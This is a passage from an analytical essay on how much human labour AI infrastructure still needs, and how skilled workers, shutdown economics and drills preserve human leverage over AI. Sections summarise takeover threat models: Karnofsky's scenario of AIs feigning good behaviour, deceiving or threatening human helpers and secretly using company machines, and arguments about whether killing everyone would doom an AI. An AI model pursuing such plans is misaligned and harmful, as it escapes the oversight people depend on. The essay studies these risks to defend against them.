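Lee's strongest point, illustrated by his example of the Chilean mine, is that the remaining work can't move to wherever the people are, though the formula assumes it can. Filling one post around the clock takes 4.2 people, so keeping one person at each of 20,000 sites at all times would take 84,000 people, however little each of them did.

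The last 1% is also the hardest part to automate, because it contains the faults that nobody planned for. Xiaomi's robots in a working factory fit one kind of nut with 98% success, compared with a standard of 99% for people. Леви reports in *Разработчики Xiaomi отправили парочку испытуемых на реальный завод* that, according to Xiaomi, the robots' success rate in unusual situations rose from nearly 37% to just over 63% during the trial. That is fast progress, but robots that fail more than a third of the time in such situations still need a person nearby.

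### People with earpieces

Cotra suggests a weaker milestone that could come much sooner. Unskilled people would wear cameras and earpieces, and AI would tell them what to do, so it would need human hands but no human experts. Lee agrees that this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. They differ widely on how many people it would take. All of these numbers are guesses:

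| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficient AI | More likely than not within 10 years | Median of 50 years |
| People who sustain AI today | Tens of millions | Didn't dispute her figure |
| People needed once AI directs the work | Perhaps thousands, alongside millions of robots | Tens of millions at first, later anywhere from millions to hundreds of millions |

Cotra cares about how many people AI still needs because a hostile AI that needed only a few thousand might get by with those it could coerce and those willing to help.

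A worker with an earpiece is using a maintenance copilot but has no maintenance skills herself. When language models were given faults that their flowcharts didn't cover, they often recommended a step that didn't apply, and an unskilled worker would carry it out. The milestone therefore depends on whether AI can learn what experts know but haven't written down.

Cotra expects AI to learn experts' know-how by training on their work or by trial and error. Trial and error is slow in a fab. If each attempt took three months and an AI had to see the finished chip before trying again, it would get about 40 attempts in ten years. Fabs speed this up by testing many settings in parallel and measuring wafers after single steps, and a cleverer system would learn more from each test. Even so, training on experts' work looks far more promising than starting from textbooks, and it has to happen while there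 are still experts to learn from.

### Whether killing everyone would doom the AI

AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everybody today would probably destroy itself as well. Its essay responds to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead within the same second. The group replies that power stations need operators, GPUs last about five to seven years, and the engineers who can make new ones learned much of their craft through apprenticeship.

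AI Impacts accepts that a sufficiently capable AI might work out how to maintain its chips, power and data centers alone, but says the AI would be risking its future on skills it had never tested. Hands as good as ours wouldn't be enough either, since most people have good hands and still can't do most trades.

The AI could test its skills first, but AI Impacts thinks people would notice, because an AI running its own chip factory is much easier to detect than one hiding its intentions. That argument is weaker now that companies pay for AI to schedule fabs and run cooling plants, because an AI might be able to test its skills openly through work its customers ordered.

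AI could also enslave or persuade the people who have the skills, but that would mean controlling a large group spread around the world, which AI Impacts considers much harder than winning over a few people. This is a good reply if Lee's numbers are right, but a poor one if AI needs thousands of people, as Cotra suggests.

The last objection is that the AI might not care about surviving. AI Impacts answers that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize power, though it admits that some humans kill others and then themselves.

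One reader commented that the essay overstates the obstacles because it leaves out how an AI that wanted to solve them would go about it. The criticism is fair, since solar panels and salvaged chips could keep a small population of AIs running past the first failures. The essay's argument is still a good reason to doubt a sudden attack while robots are as limited as they are now. Cotra agrees that AIs would have to become self-sufficient before they could kill everyone without dooming themselves, but she thinks they might take control earlier and keep people alive to do the physical work.

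### Humanoid robots in late 2026

Shipments of humanoid robots have grown fast. Estimates for 2025 range from just over 13,000 (Omdia, a research firm, reported in Fortune, 2026) to more than 18,000 (IDC, 2026). Shipments in the first nine months of 2026 passed 38,000, according to figures in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Lee said that a rapid takeoff in numbers, even of mediocre robots, would be a sign that he was wrong, so this growth counts somewhat in Cotra's favor.

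The shipment figures would matter more if more of the robots were doing industrial work. Counterpoint Research (2026) estimates that 13% of shipments in the first half of the year went to manufacturing and 5% to logistics, or about 4,000 robots. More than 60% went to entertainment, data collection and research. A rival firm, cited in WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026), puts the share in "industrial and commercial" uses above 70%, but that category may include shop guides and receptionists.

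Robot makers say little about how long their robots run between failures. The city of Beijing has set a 2028 target of more than 2,000 hours between failures and a working life of over five years, as 程 (2026) reports in *小螺号｜2000小时无故障写进硬指标，机器人要先“用得住*.

If robots repaired one another, with each working *M* hours between failures and each repair taking *r* hours of another robot's time, the fleet would spend about *r*/*M* of its time on repairs. That is 0.2% with 2,000 hours between failures and four hours per repair, and 16% with 100 hours between failures and 16 hours per repair. Even unreliable robots could therefore maintain one another if they were able to do the repairs and had the parts, so Lee's point about reliability is less decisive than it looks.

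Parts may be the bigger problem. A manager at the warehouse robot company Geek+ told 彭 (2026, *人形机器人的寿命短板*) that leading robot hands last 300,000 to 500,000 grasps, while a warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 a day. At that rate, a hand would last one or two months, and a million such robots could use up 6 to 12 million hands a year. Another company said that one model of hand broke after lifting 5 kilograms about 50 times, though the hand's maker called this an isolated case. Simple two-finger grippers last much longer but can't handle as many objects.

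The paid work is mostly repetitive:

- At a BMW plant in South Carolina, the robot Figure 02 loaded 90,000 metal parts in 11 months, according to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*. It ran for 1,250 hours, about 26 hours a week, and did the same operation throughout.
- At a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, about a dozen robots loaded 60,000 parts in a year with over 98% success. Each load took 35 to 40 seconds, compared with 15 for a skilled worker, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. At that pace the parts account for only about 625 hours, so the reported 1,000 hours of running time are probably for all the robots together, or under 100 hours each.
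- AgiBot's robots load tablets into test equipment at 310 an hour with over 99.9% success, according to IIoT World. The company says it fixed dozens of problems after they arrived at the factory.
- UBTech, which has a partnership with the chipmaker Texas Instruments, admits that its Walker S2 achieves 30% to 50% of a person's productivity, according to Jacobs, in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*. People also have to change its hands between tasks.

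### What robots could take over in the stack

In early 2026 Epoch AI, a research group, rated how well robots of any shape could do particular tasks. Some of these tasks resemble jobs in the AI stack, though the match is rough:

| Job in the stack | Similar task for a robot | State in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection rounds | Moving around a site and inspecting equipment | In commercial use |
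| Bringing parts from a storeroom | Picking items of different weights | In commercial use |
| Replacing cables inside a server | Connecting cables inside a PC case | Significant limits in the lab |
| Rebuilding a pump or a vacuum chamber | Assembling furniture | Early research |

Robots are most likely to take over next in data centers and new fabs, because the owners can design the buildings and machines for robots. The battery maker CATL already uses humanoid robots to plug flexible cables into battery packs and claims 99% reliability. It will probably be much longer before robots take over rebuilding old equipment, joining high-voltage cables or repairing lines after a storm.

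### What a measured headcount would need

Cotra wants somebody to map the whole stack, record what people and robots do at each step, and ask how many people could die today without affecting the AIs. The answer would depend on how long the AIs had to keep running. For a week, they would need grid operators, technicians and people to deliver fuel. For ten years, they would also need transformer winders, lithography engineers and their suppliers.

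Researchers would also have to decide how to count people who serve everyone, such as electrical line workers. It would be better to count the people who maintain the equipment AI could keep using if everything else shut down than to count a share of all workers based on how much AI uses. If data centers used 5% of American electricity, their share of the country's 127,400 line workers would be about 6,400 people. But 6,400 people couldn't keep the national grid running, and a data center with its own power station might need very few line workers.

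An estimate of how many people AI still needs would have to separate people AI could direct from people whose knowledge it needs. A data center could start by logging every time somebody touched a machine over several months, and noting whether a newcomer following spoken instructions could have done the job. Chip factories, substations and pump factories could do the same. Rare failures would need a longer record or a staged test, because AI seems to need fewer people in months when nothing unusual breaks.

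## What losing these skills would do to human leverage

The number of people AI needs matters partly because those people could refuse to work. That is one form of leverage, which means the power to change what an AI system does, or what its owners do with it, because they need you or because you can do without them. Control over the AI stack gives people leverage in three ways, and each depends on different skills:

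| Source of leverage | Example | Skills it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding work | Engineers refuse to service EUV machines | Skills that few people have and that AI can't supply to a replacement |
| Doing without AI | A utility switches off its AI and runs the grid itself | Manual fallback, such as finding faults unaided or starting pumps by hand |
| Inspecting and altering equipment | Engineers search a chip design for hidden circuits | Reading hardware code, tracing wiring, measuring what a machine is doing |

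AI tools can weaken two sources of human leverage at different speeds. A maintenance copilot reduces technicians' power to withhold work as soon as it lets a newcomer replace them, even if the technicians have lost none of their skills. People's ability to do without AI fades more slowly, as they lose practice and employers train fewer apprentices.

### Power station workers in Ulster, 1974

In May 1974 the Ulster Workers' Council, a group of Protestant loyalists, called a general strike in Northern Ireland to end the Executive, a new regional government in which unionists shared power with Irish nationalists. Power station workers cut electricity output to between a third and two-fifths of normal, and factories closed. On the fourteenth day of the strike, the unionist members resigned and the Executive collapsed.

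The authorities had planned for a strike by manual workers. According to the Northern Ireland Department of Commerce's *May 1974 UWC Strike* (1974), troops would take over the unskilled and semi-skilled jobs while technical staff kept running the stations. The Army had soldiers ready at 48 hours' notice, but middle managers at the Belfast and Ballylumford stations signed a declaration that they would stop work if troops came in. Not all of them supported the strike. Melaugh's day-by-day chronology, *Ulster Workers' Council Strike*, lists power station technicians among the strike's opponents in the first week.

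The electricity service's chairman and engineering director advised that soldiers and senior managers couldn't keep the power on by themselves. After the strike, the Army estimated that training soldiers for every vital job would take at least two years and might still not be enough. Supplying petrol was much easier. On May 27 troops took over two oil depots and 21 filling stations. Trouble with a standby generator delayed them for most of the first day, but they were delivering fuel that night.

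An earlier strike in London shows how much the technical staff mattered. In December 1949, 1,300 manual workers walked out of three power stations, and the government sent in soldiers and sailors. Papers Past's *Servicemen Take Over London Power Stations; Men on Strike*, a newspaper report from the time, says that technicians, draughtsmen and accountants volunteered to keep the stations running until the servicemen arrived. The manual jobs were probably similar in both strikes, but in London the replacements had technical staff to direct them.

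The UWC also won for reasons other than skill. The Executive's unionist opponents had won 11 of Northern Ireland's 12 seats in the February election, according to the Irish News' *Authorities fatally underestimated strength of Ulster Workers' Council strike*. Strikers also blocked roads and threatened people who tried to work. Part of the shortage of replacements was due to reluctance. Knox (1974) reported in *Stopping Ulster's clock* that senior officers advised against using troops for civilian jobs. Still, to overrule those officers, ministers would have had to ignore the electricity service's own engineers.

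The strike also hurt people the UWC wanted to spare. The UWC asked for industry to lose power while homes and farms kept it, which the electricity service could not arrange. The service could cut off a single large consumer, though, and the Department had it cut off one firm. Grid workers who wanted to stop only AI would be in a better position than the UWC, because a large data center usually has its own substation.

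### Air traffic controllers, 1981

American air traffic controllers had a rarer skill than most of the Ulster strikers, but their strike failed. On August 3, 1981, about 11,400 of the 17,272 controllers walked out, according to *Air Traffic Control System*, a special investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board. The strike, mainly over pay, hours and retirement, was illegal because they were federal employees. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return and fired those who didn't.

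Butterworth, Schultz and Schultz, in *More Than a Labor Dispute*, count about 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 non-striking controllers and 900 military controllers among the people who took over. Time's *Turbulence in the Tower* puts the number of military controllers at 500, from an available pool of 10,000. The airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had prepared for a strike well in advance. Traffic was back to 75% of normal within two days, according to ABA Journal's *August 5, 1981*.

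Roughly a third of the usual staff handled about four-fifths of the flights. Major airports halved their schedules at peak hours, and staff at the Atlanta control center worked ten-hour days, six days a week, for the next year. The NTSB concluded that the FAA had kept its basic safety procedures.

The strikers were right that they would be hard to replace. *Recovery of the FAA Air Traffic Control Specialist Workforce, 1981-1992* (Broach, 1998) describes a hiring program that tested more than 400,000 applicants and took until 1992. In September 1990, the FAA still had about 2,400 fewer fully qualified controllers than before the strike, according to GAO's *Aviation Safety*. But the government only needed enough people to run a smaller service while it trained the rest.

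Suppose a service needs at least *n* people to keep going and *N* people are able to do the work. A refusal stops the service only if the share who refuse is more than

1 − *n*/*N*

During the 1981 US air traffic controllers' strike, about 5,900 people kept most flights going. Including military controllers, about 27,000 people could in principle have done this work, so 78% of them would have had to refuse in order to stop those flights. Only about 42% did. This calculation overstates how many replacements were readily available, because military controllers needed some local training before they could take over a busy airport. It still shows why the strike failed even though two-thirds of civilian controllers joined it.

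During a strike, data center owners can similarly call on supervisors, technicians from other sites and the equipment makers' staff, and run fewer machines. If copilots let people with little training do the repairs, *N* grows and a strike becomes harder to win. Software that could teach soldiers to run a power station in less than two years would have helped the Army a great deal in Ulster.

### Coal miners and the right to vote

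Workers' power to stop an energy supply may have had much larger effects than a change of government. In *Carbon democracy* (2009), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues that it helped working people in industrial countries win the vote and other democratic rights. Energy Transition's *How coal and oil impact democracy differently* (2017) summarizes his view that democracy comes about when the public develops "the means to withhold consent".

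Miners dug the coal, railway workers moved it and stokers fed it into furnaces, so workers at any of these points could stop the supply. Miners also worked underground, far from managers, which made it easier to organize. *Democracy and fossil fuels* quotes a passage from Mitchell's book saying that workers in earlier times had plenty of demands but lacked an effective way to make powerful people listen. Coal gave miners one because factories, offices and homes all depended on it.

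According to Mitchell, oil changed this. It needs fewer workers for the same energy, and they work above ground where managers can watch them. Pipelines and pumps replace railway crews. If a strike or a war closes one route, tankers can take another.

Coal can't be the whole explanation for democracy. Finland, which had almost no coal, adopted universal suffrage in 1906. But it did so after a general strike, which supports Mitchell's broader point that people gain rights when others need their work.

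Data center workers have less leverage than chipmaking workers, much as oil workers had less than coal miners. A large data center employs few people once it is built, and its owner can often move the computing work elsewhere if one site stops. All the most advanced chips, however, pass through a few fabs and through machines that one company services. Engineers at the fabs and at that company could slow the growth of AI considerably by refusing to work, but existing chips would keep running for years.

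### When nobody can afford to switch AI off

A law or contract may give people the right to switch off an AI system, but that right is of little use if they can't manage without the system. The British government faced a similar problem during the 1974 Ulster Workers' Council strike in Northern Ireland. It declared a state of emergency on the fifth day but never sent troops into the power stations, which they couldn't run.

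The same reasoning applies to an AI system that people suspect is dangerous. Let *p* be the chance that leaving it on leads to a disaster, *H* the cost of that disaster, *c* the daily cost of losing the service and *d* the number of days until people can provide the service themselves. Switching it off is worthwhile if

*p* × *H* > *c* × *d*

Suppose the disaster would cost $10 billion and each day without the service costs $200 million. If trained crews can take over in two days, switching off costs $400 million and makes sense once the chance of disaster passes 4%. If the crews have lost their skills and need 30 days, switching off costs $6 billion and makes sense only once the chance passes 60%. Early warnings are rarely that clear, so officials would probably wait.

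They might wait even longer than the formula suggests, because they would be causing a certain blackout to prevent a disaster that might not happen, and people would blame them for the blackout.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that handing work to AI doesn't disempower people if they keep real decision rights, ways to replace the AI, and institutions able to change the arrangement. By that standard, losing a skill seriously harms human control when it leaves people with no way to replace the AI.

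People could replace one company's AI with another's, which would require no manual skill. That would be enough if only one product had a fault. It would be much less reassuring if people had come to distrust AI systems in general, or if the fault came from something both products shared, such as a model or data center.

The FAA's position in 1981 is close to the one people would want with AI. It had a plan, substitutes who knew the work, a way to run a smaller service safely, and enough experienced controllers left to train new ones. A utility that turned off its AI after its last capable operators had retired would have to rebuild those skills with nobody to teach them.

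### Checking what the machines are doing

People who can inspect and alter equipment don't have to rely on an AI system's account of what it is doing. They can also shut the equipment down safely. In Ulster, senior managers had to persuade the technical staff at Ballylumford to run the machinery down in stages, because stopping it abruptly could have damaged it. Cutting the power to a cooling plant is easy, but stopping it so that it can be restarted takes someone who knows the plant.

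Some checks need only basic physics. The formula for how fast a rack's water heats up after a cooling failure also works for water that is still flowing, which warms by

Δ*T* = *P* / (*ṁc*)

where *ṁ* is the mass of water flowing through the rack each second, and *P* and *c* mean the same as before. With two kilograms of water a second, a rack running at 120 kilowatts warms the water by about 14 °C. At 24 kilowatts the rise is about 3 °C. If the software reports that the rack is nearly idle but a separate thermometer shows a rise of 14 °C, someone is using the chips.

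A technician can use a thermometer to check whether machines reported as idle are running, if she knows where to put it and doesn't take the reading from the software she is checking. Temperature doesn't show what the chips are computing, so this check would miss a system that did forbidden work on machines it reported as busy. Detecting that requires people who understand the software, the network and perhaps the chip itself, and AI is already taking over much of the writing and checking of hardware code.

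### Whose side skilled workers are on

The people who maintain AI might not refuse to work when they should, or might refuse for bad reasons. Skilled workers don't represent humanity. They work for employers, have families to support and often disagree with one another. When US air traffic controllers went on strike in 1981, thousands of supervisors and controllers kept working. In 1974, strikers in Northern Ireland used their leverage, with help from armed groups, to bring down a power-sharing government.

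This is a strong objection to relying on strikes. It matters less for the other two sources of leverage, because they don't require workers to defy anyone. A company or government that wants to switch off its AI can order its own staff to run the plant by hand, and a regulator can hire engineers to inspect it. Both need people with these skills who are willing to follow a lawful order.

Refusing to work can be useful even without a mass strike. The Ballylumford managers stopped the Army's plan by threatening to leave, and there can't have been many of them. A few engineers who know a system well can also warn others that something is wrong, which isn't possible if nobody understands the equipment anymore.

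### AI that hires its own helpers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AI could gain control while it still depended on people for physical work. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he considers whether AI systems could do this and leaves aside why they would want to. He assumes they are only about as capable as a person working remotely, and estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year.

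The argument then goes roughly like this:

1. Companies put AI systems to work throughout the economy because they are profitable. The systems mostly behave well while they wait for an opportunity.
2. They obtain a place where people can't easily shut them down. They could pay, deceive or threaten human helpers into renting servers and buying property, or secretly use a company's machines while appearing to do its work.
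3. They earn money there, recruit more helpers, and build or take over robots and weapons.
4. By the time the threat is obvious, they are strong enough that governments hesitate to attack.

Karnofsky accepts that people's ability to unplug servers would make this harder, but he doesn't find it very comforting. His argument is a serious problem for anyone relying on workers to refuse, because the workers might not know they were serving an AI. A technician at a rented data center would see an ordinary company's equipment, and staff at a fab would see an ordinary order for chips.

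The essay covers upkeep in much less detail. It describes a "relatively modest amount of property" that could house a huge population of AIs, but those AIs would still need electricity, cooling and repairs. A site with 100,000 accelerators drawing a kilowatt each uses 100 megawatts, so it would need a large grid connection or its own power station, and skilled people to keep either one working. The AIs could hire these people too, but any of them might notice something odd. The argument also depends on AIs around the world cooperating, including those that people were using to watch for signs of trouble.

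Human skills therefore still limit how fast such AIs could grow, and inspection becomes more important. People need to be able to find out what a data center is doing without asking the AI systems that run there. If AI became self-sufficient, the need for human upkeep would no longer limit its growth.

### Law, ownership and a few specialists

Much of the power people have over AI comes from ownership and legal authority, not from the skill to maintain its hardware. Companies own the chips and can order their staff to turn them off. Governments can fine companies, withdraw permits, close data centers or ban exports, as the MATCH Act would do for chipmaking equipment.

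In 1981 the law was firmly against the striking air traffic controllers. The government fined their union $34 million and got it decertified, which ended its right to represent them. But the government still needed people to direct aircraft, and Reagan would have been in a much weaker position if the supervisors had walked out too. Legal authority and ownership can be enough to shut down an AI system that people can do without, but shutting down one that runs the water supply or the grid also requires people who can take over its work.

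Skills can also become so rare that only a handful of people have leverage. ASML can reportedly shut off EUV machines remotely, which gives power to one company and perhaps to the Dutch government, and most of the world has no say in how they use it. The UWC had similar power over petrol. People went to its headquarters to ask for supplies, and strikers decided who counted as essential. According to the Department of Commerce, their list included farmers and doctors but left out the factories that supplied animal feed and the hospital workers doctors depended on.

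Deskilling can change who holds leverage over AI long before it ends human leverage. If thousands of employers lose their experts and one equipment maker keeps its own, an AI company has fewer people to win over. Skills are better protection when many people have them, even though a large trade is harder to coordinate than a single firm.

### Hands without knowledge

The UWC had plenty of workers but didn't understand the economy it was trying to control. The Department complains that people in responsible positions explained the economy to the strikers and helped them improve their list of essential users, which made the strikers look competent. The strikers could get this knowledge within days because experts chose to share it.

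An AI directing unskilled people through earpieces would already have the knowledge and need only their physical labor, which would put the workers in a weak position. Suppose it needs 5,000 people. If only 10,000 people have the necessary skill, just over half of them can stop the work by refusing. If a billion people could follow its instructions, more than 99.9995% would have to refuse. The AI could replace any worker who objected, much as the authorities in 1949 could send servicemen into the London power stations.

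People would keep some leverage even without these skills. Until robots can do the physical work, an AI will still need some people, and an unskilled worker inside a data center can open a breaker or turn away a delivery. A small number of people could do this in time to prevent harm if they knew what was happening. But they wouldn't know how to run the pumps, grid or hospital systems that had depended on the machines they stopped. Once they needed those services back, they would have to ask the AI to restart them.

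## Measures that keep the skills in human hands

Governments, utilities and chipmakers already take several measures that could slow the loss of repair skills. A measure preserves skill only if it makes people do the work without AI, because people who have forgotten how to do a job can still meet a rule that requires someone to be present or a written plan to exist. Grid restoration drills and reactor operators' yearly tests make people practise, but they mostly reach control-room staff.

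### Advice on AI in control systems

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps and breakers. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

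The agencies' remedy is mostly training. They recommend that staff learn to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a voltage reading or what they can see and hear. This gives staff some practice, for example when a technician feels a bearing before accepting the AI's diagnosis. But the agencies don't say how often staff should do this, and their advice on lost skills doesn't include running the plant with the AI off. They also argue that keeping people involved in decisions maintains their training, but that depends on what those people do. An operator gets practice from working out a setting before seeing the AI's choice, but little from approving the AI's choices all day.

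The agencies' more useful technical advice is that companies should be able to return any AI-run process to conventional automation or manual control, and should negotiate the conditions under which operators can turn off a product's AI features. The agencies also think language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". A company could follow all this advice by falling back on conventional software and still have nobody who could run the pumps by hand. The advice is voluntary and includes no estimate of the cost.

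A newer program, CI Fortify, aims to keep essential services running while they are disconnected from other networks during a cyberattack or conflict. CISA launched it in May 2026, and its recovery advice includes practising the switch to manual systems, according to the American Hospital Association (2026). In July, CISA (2026) and Australia's cyber agency added joint advice on isolation plans, which operators should test regularly. Australia's target is for operators to be able to run completely disconnected for three months, iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops* reports. In a full test, a company's staff would have to work without cloud AI or suppliers' remote help. AI on the site's own computers would keep running unless someone switched it off.

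### Manual switches

In December 2019, Congress passed the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, which set up a two-year program for national laboratories and volunteer energy companies to study ways to protect critical control systems, such as analog devices and physical controls. Its sponsors reasoned that with these protections, attackers would "have to actually physically touch the equipment", according to Power Magazine. The act authorized $10 million for the program and $1.5 million for a working group and reports, and gave agencies no new power to regulate, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile.

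The Department of Energy's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force* lists the task force's results: a national engineering strategy, a searchable table of more than 75 security standards, a reference design for electrical control systems, and 20 categories of weakness in industrial controls. These could help engineers design safer equipment, but they don't provide substations with manual switches or staff with practice using them.

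Utilities have a more practical project, the "MacGyver Project", which covers how to run the grid without its digital controls. Kauffman reports in *The ‘MacGyver Project’* that Scott Aaronson of the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association for investor-owned utilities, wants substations to keep "pistol grip handles", which let a worker open or close a circuit by hand. Such controls help only if crews know how to use them, as Ukraine's did in 2015.

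### Cutting power to a military base

Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires each military department to hold black start exercises on at least five bases a year through fiscal year 2032. In these exercises, the base loses outside power before its generators start. An exercise can last up to five days, and planners may leave out housing and shops.

The order matters because a generator can pass a routine test and still fail to supply what a building needs in an outage. Gest (2025), in *USACE Black Start Exercise Brings Light to Readiness*, reports that monthly tests at some bases ran the engines for a few minutes without disconnecting the building from the grid, so nobody learned which rooms the generator could supply or whether a wiring mistake had left something out. At some bases, critical systems failed to start or failed within an hour, according to the U.S. Army's *Cutting the Cord to Test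 Energy Resilience*.

Fort Stewart in Georgia cut its own power at 8:30 a.m. on April 8, 2026. Staff knew the month but not the day. For about a year they had practised by cutting one circuit a month there and one at the nearby airfield, and had fixed the generator problems they found. *Fort Stewart-Hunter Army Airfield goes dark for Black Start* (Steber, 2026) reports that more than 15 evaluators watched, but the exercise had no pass mark. Without one, commanders have less reason to hide problems, but it is harder to tell whether the staff are getting better.

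In testimony reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine (2019), the Pentagon put the cost of each exercise at $250,000 to $500,000. At that price, 15 exercises a year across the Army, Navy and Air Force would cost $3.75 million to $7.5 million.

There is little evidence on how much skill the exercises preserve. Less than a month after a successful test at Fort Knox in Kentucky, a real circuit failure cut power to part of the base, and staff restored it in about an hour, according to the U.S. Army's *Real world energy outage demonstrates effectiveness of Fort Knox power resilience plans*. They might have done as well without the drill. An eight-hour exercise like Fort Stewart's also can't test everything that a long outage would, such as the ten days Fort Knox went without power after an ice storm in 2009.

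Crews have to start and repair generators during these drills, but they could still ask an AI assistant running in a distant data center for help. Planners could prevent this by cutting the base's internet connection too. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a harder exercise on Plum Island, New York, in 2018, in which more than 100 specialists restored power during simulated cyberattacks. EIS Council, which promotes its own blackout exercises, says it lasted a week. The participants were experts with special tools, so the exercise provides little evidence of how a utility's ordinary night shift would cope.

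### Shared spare transformers

Utilities can keep spare transformers so that they don't have to wait years for a factory to build one, and sharing reduces how many they need. Suppose a utility expects an average of *λ* transformers to fail while it waits for a replacement. If failures are independent, the chance of more than *k* failures is

1 − Σ *e*^−*λ* *λ*^*i* / *i*!, summed from *i* = 0 to *k*

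With *λ* = 0.2, one spare leaves a 1.8% chance of running short, so a utility that wants the chance below 1% needs two. Ten such utilities acting alone would need 20 spares. If they shared, *λ* would be 2 and six spares would be enough. At an 8% cost of capital, a $5 million spare costs about $400,000 a year to hold, so holding 14 fewer would save about $5.6 million a year.

Real savings are smaller because utilities use different voltages and designs, and an attack could destroy many transformers at once. The Edison Electric Institute has run a sharing program since 2006. Members must keep an agreed number of spares and, once the president has declared an emergency, sell them to any member that loses a substation in a terrorist attack. Another group of utilities set up Grid Assurance, a company that stores spares for subscribers.

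Spare transformers give factories more time to build replacements, but they don't give transformer winders any practice. They preserve installation skills only if crews rehearse moving and connecting them. In a 2012 test, the US government and several companies moved three specially designed transformers from St. Louis to Houston and had them working in under a week.

### Learning from the equipment maker

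The skills that chipmakers' engineers learn in ASML's courses will fade without practice. Joint service contracts, which customers such as TSMC reportedly have, can provide that practice by giving the engineers regular repair work.

Training technicians during repairs costs a fab money in lost production. If a supervised trainee takes two hours longer over a repair, and a stopped machine costs €1,000 a minute, the fab loses €120,000. Performance-based service contracts like Lam Research's give the equipment maker a reason to use its own fastest engineers. A buyer could ask for its own technicians to do a fixed share of the repairs, and to make their own diagnosis before seeing the software's. Otherwise they may learn only how to operate the maker's diagnostic tool. In its CI Fortify advice, CISA also wants equipment vendors to remove barriers to isolation and recovery, according to Cybersecurity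 Dive.

### The European oversight duty

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI, which includes AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The requirement takes effect for these systems on December 2, 2027. It was due in August 2026, but the EU postponed it in an amending law that took effect in July, the National Law Review reported.

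Suppliers will have to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them safely. Companies using them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

The act requires someone who can stop the AI, but it doesn't require anyone to know how to run the plant afterwards. Regulators could read "competence" to include that ability. The duty may also leave out much of the AI in data centers. The act's introductory text gives fire alarm controls in cloud computing centers as an example of a safety component, so software that only saves cooling energy may not count as one.

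### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Does someone do the work without AI? | Who has to do it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's advice on AI | Only if the company chooses to practise | Nobody | Unknown |
| CI Fortify isolation tests | Without cloud AI, if the company runs the test | Nobody | Unknown |
| Analog controls program | No, it mainly produced documents | Volunteers | $11.5 million authorized |
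| Military base exercises | Yes for generators, though AI advice may stay available | US military departments | $250,000–$500,000 each in 2019 |
| Shared spare transformers | Only if crews rehearse | Members, by agreement | About $400,000 a year per spare in the example above |
| Training and joint service | Yes, if staff also diagnose | Parties to the contract | Courses and slower repairs |
| EU oversight duty | No, someone must be able to monitor and stop the AI | Suppliers and users of covered AI | Compliance, with fines for breaches |

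Of these measures, only the EU duty legally binds private companies, and it doesn't require anyone to practise. The base exercises make people practise, but the military, unlike a private company, can't lose customers to a competitor that skips such exercises.

### What practice costs

Drills meant to prepare people for power outages can cause real ones. *Fort Bragg apologizes for faux power outage* (Myers, 2019) describes how Fort Bragg in North Carolina cut its power for half a day without warning in April 2019, then told residents it was a drill and apologized. The hospital kept its power. Some residents were upset, while one commented that a spoiled gallon of milk was a small sacrifice.

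At a data center, a drill that goes wrong could stop customers' computing. Let *n* be the number of drills a year, *q* the chance that a drill causes an outage, *r* the number of control failures a year and *s* the reduction that practice makes in the chance that a failure becomes an outage. Drills reduce the number of outages if

*n* × *q* < *r* × *s*

Suppose a site drills monthly, one drill in 1,000 causes an outage, the controls fail once every 20 years, and practice cuts the chance that such a failure causes an outage from 60% to 20%. The drills then cause 0.012 outages a year and prevent 0.02. If one drill in 500 caused an outage, the drills would cause more outages than they prevented. Operators don't publish how often drills cause outages, so this could be true at some sites. But outages during drills usually do less harm, because staff are already at the controls and can choose a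 quiet day. Fort Stewart's practice of starting with one circuit probably lowers the risk too, and Gest reports a spotless safety record for the Army's program.

Running a plant by hand also wastes energy. Suppose a 100-megawatt data center uses 8 megawatts for cooling under AI control, and the AI saves 30%, as Google reported. Cooling by hand would then take about 11.4 megawatts. At $60 a megawatt-hour, the extra energy would cost $1.8 million a year if operators always ran the cooling by hand, which is a good argument for keeping AI control. Practicing for four hours a month would cost only about $10,000 a year, so energy use is a poor reason not to practice.

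Competition is a harder problem, because a company that pays for skills it rarely uses could lose ground to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues discuss a similar problem with human oversight. The size of the disadvantage depends on the business. Five extra technicians at $150,000 each would cost the data center $750,000 a year, about 1.4% of its $53 million electricity bill, which is unlikely to decide which AI company wins. In an EUV fab, giving 50 engineers one day each on a production machine would cost €72 million at €1,000 a minute. Chipmakers could avoid most of this by sharing the cost of a practice machine at a training center, though it wouldn't reproduce every fault of a machine in daily use.

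### Who could pay

Companies also underinvest in practice because other people bear much of the cost of a blackout. Regulated electricity prices offer a way to share the expense. In much of the United States, a regulator lets a utility collect

revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + *r* × *B*

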